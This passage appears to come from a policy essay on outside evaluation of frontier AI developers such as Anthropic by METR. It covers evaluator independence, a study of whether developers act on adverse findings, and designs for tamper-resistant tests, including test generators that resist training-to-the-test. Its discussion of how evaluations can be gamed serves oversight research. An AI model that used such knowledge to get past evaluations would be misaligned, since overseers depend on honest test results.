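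In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. After its first review of an Anthropic report, it also acknowledged that its practices would not have held up against a developer who tried to game them. Critics are therefore right that METR is no substitute for a regulator, though METR never said it was one. The danger is that others treat it as one, much as the Nimrod team treated QinetiQ's approval as proof that somebody independent had checked the work.

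The October terms address some of the risk of bias. Anthropic's contract separates the embedded team from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets more obviously than METR's judgement, but it should also help prevent friendly collaboration from influencing an assessment.

The problem of independence extends beyond METR, because few people understand frontier AI well and they move between the organisations involved. Of the people who contributed to *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and another now works for the California office that receives the companies' reports. In her letter to the minister, Onwurah complained of "a clear conflict of interest" after the chair of ARIA, a British public research agency, took a lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep both jobs. None of this shows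 that anybody gave dishonest advice, but it does mean that a government can't get independence simply by moving the review from a nonprofit to a public office.

### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

A developer may do nothing about an assessor's findings, even when the assessor has good access and complete freedom to publish. Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence of this in their paper *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings.

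Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. The researchers classed 179 as significant risks. For each one, they looked for a specific, proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding. They found none for 154 (86%).

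The 86% figure is better evidence that outsiders can't tell whether companies responded to the warnings than that companies ignored them. A developer may fix a flaw quietly because announcing it would help attackers, or may have been working on it before the evaluator reported it. Anthropic's correction about training pressure in its pilot report shows that some responses happen before the review comes out. In the British nuclear process, outsiders can tell whether anyone responded because ONR publishes the exchange.

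Governments did little more with the findings. They took up 40 of the 211 in policy documents or decisions, but only one case involved binding action. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up. The least demanding rule would require developers to reply. A developer could still reject a finding but would have to explain why, and the next assessor could start from that explanation.

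### Tests and evidence that outsiders can check

There are ways to check a developer besides giving a few trusted people access. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If anyone can rerun a test, readers don't have to trust the person who first ran it.

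Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a broader argument for publishing evidence, again giving her own views and not METR's, six weeks before METR's study of Anthropic appeared. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety cases, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger, so outside investigators should behave like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers of that evidence would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but not that they had made every difficult judgement correctly.

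She gives three benefits. Competitors could learn from one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from moving fast, could help set standards. And people could evaluate the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The team described its methods in an appendix but did not release its prompts or code. She thought a careful reader could interpret the results about as well as she could. The study of Anthropic falls well short of that standard. Cotra had acknowledged that companies' intellectual property would make complete openness impossible.

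Once a repeatable test is public, a developer can train a model on it. One solution is to publish a program that generates tests instead of the tests themselves. For the practice network used in the argument that a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks, the evaluator could publish the program that builds such networks, wait until the developer had finalized the model, and only then draw the random number that determines the particular network. The developer would know in advance what kind of test to expect, but not the answer. Afterwards, anyone with access to the model could build the same network and check the result.

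This works for released models, although the public version may refuse a task that the evaluator ran with safeguards off. It works less well for a model that only employees can use, and hardly at all for a claim about how a company works, such as METR's estimate that AI causes 80% of the acceleration. Checking that claim requires looking at the company's records.

For claims of that kind, a second reader may be the best available check. Anthropic wants several evaluators at its highest level of access, each publishing its own analysis. If two teams read the same confidential evidence and each published an estimate before seeing the other's, outsiders would learn how much the estimate depends on who reads the evidence. METR could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the redacted pages, a short code calculated from their exact contents. If Anthropic released the pages in a few years,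 once they no longer helped its competitors, anyone could confirm that they were the same ones and judge whether METR had read them well.
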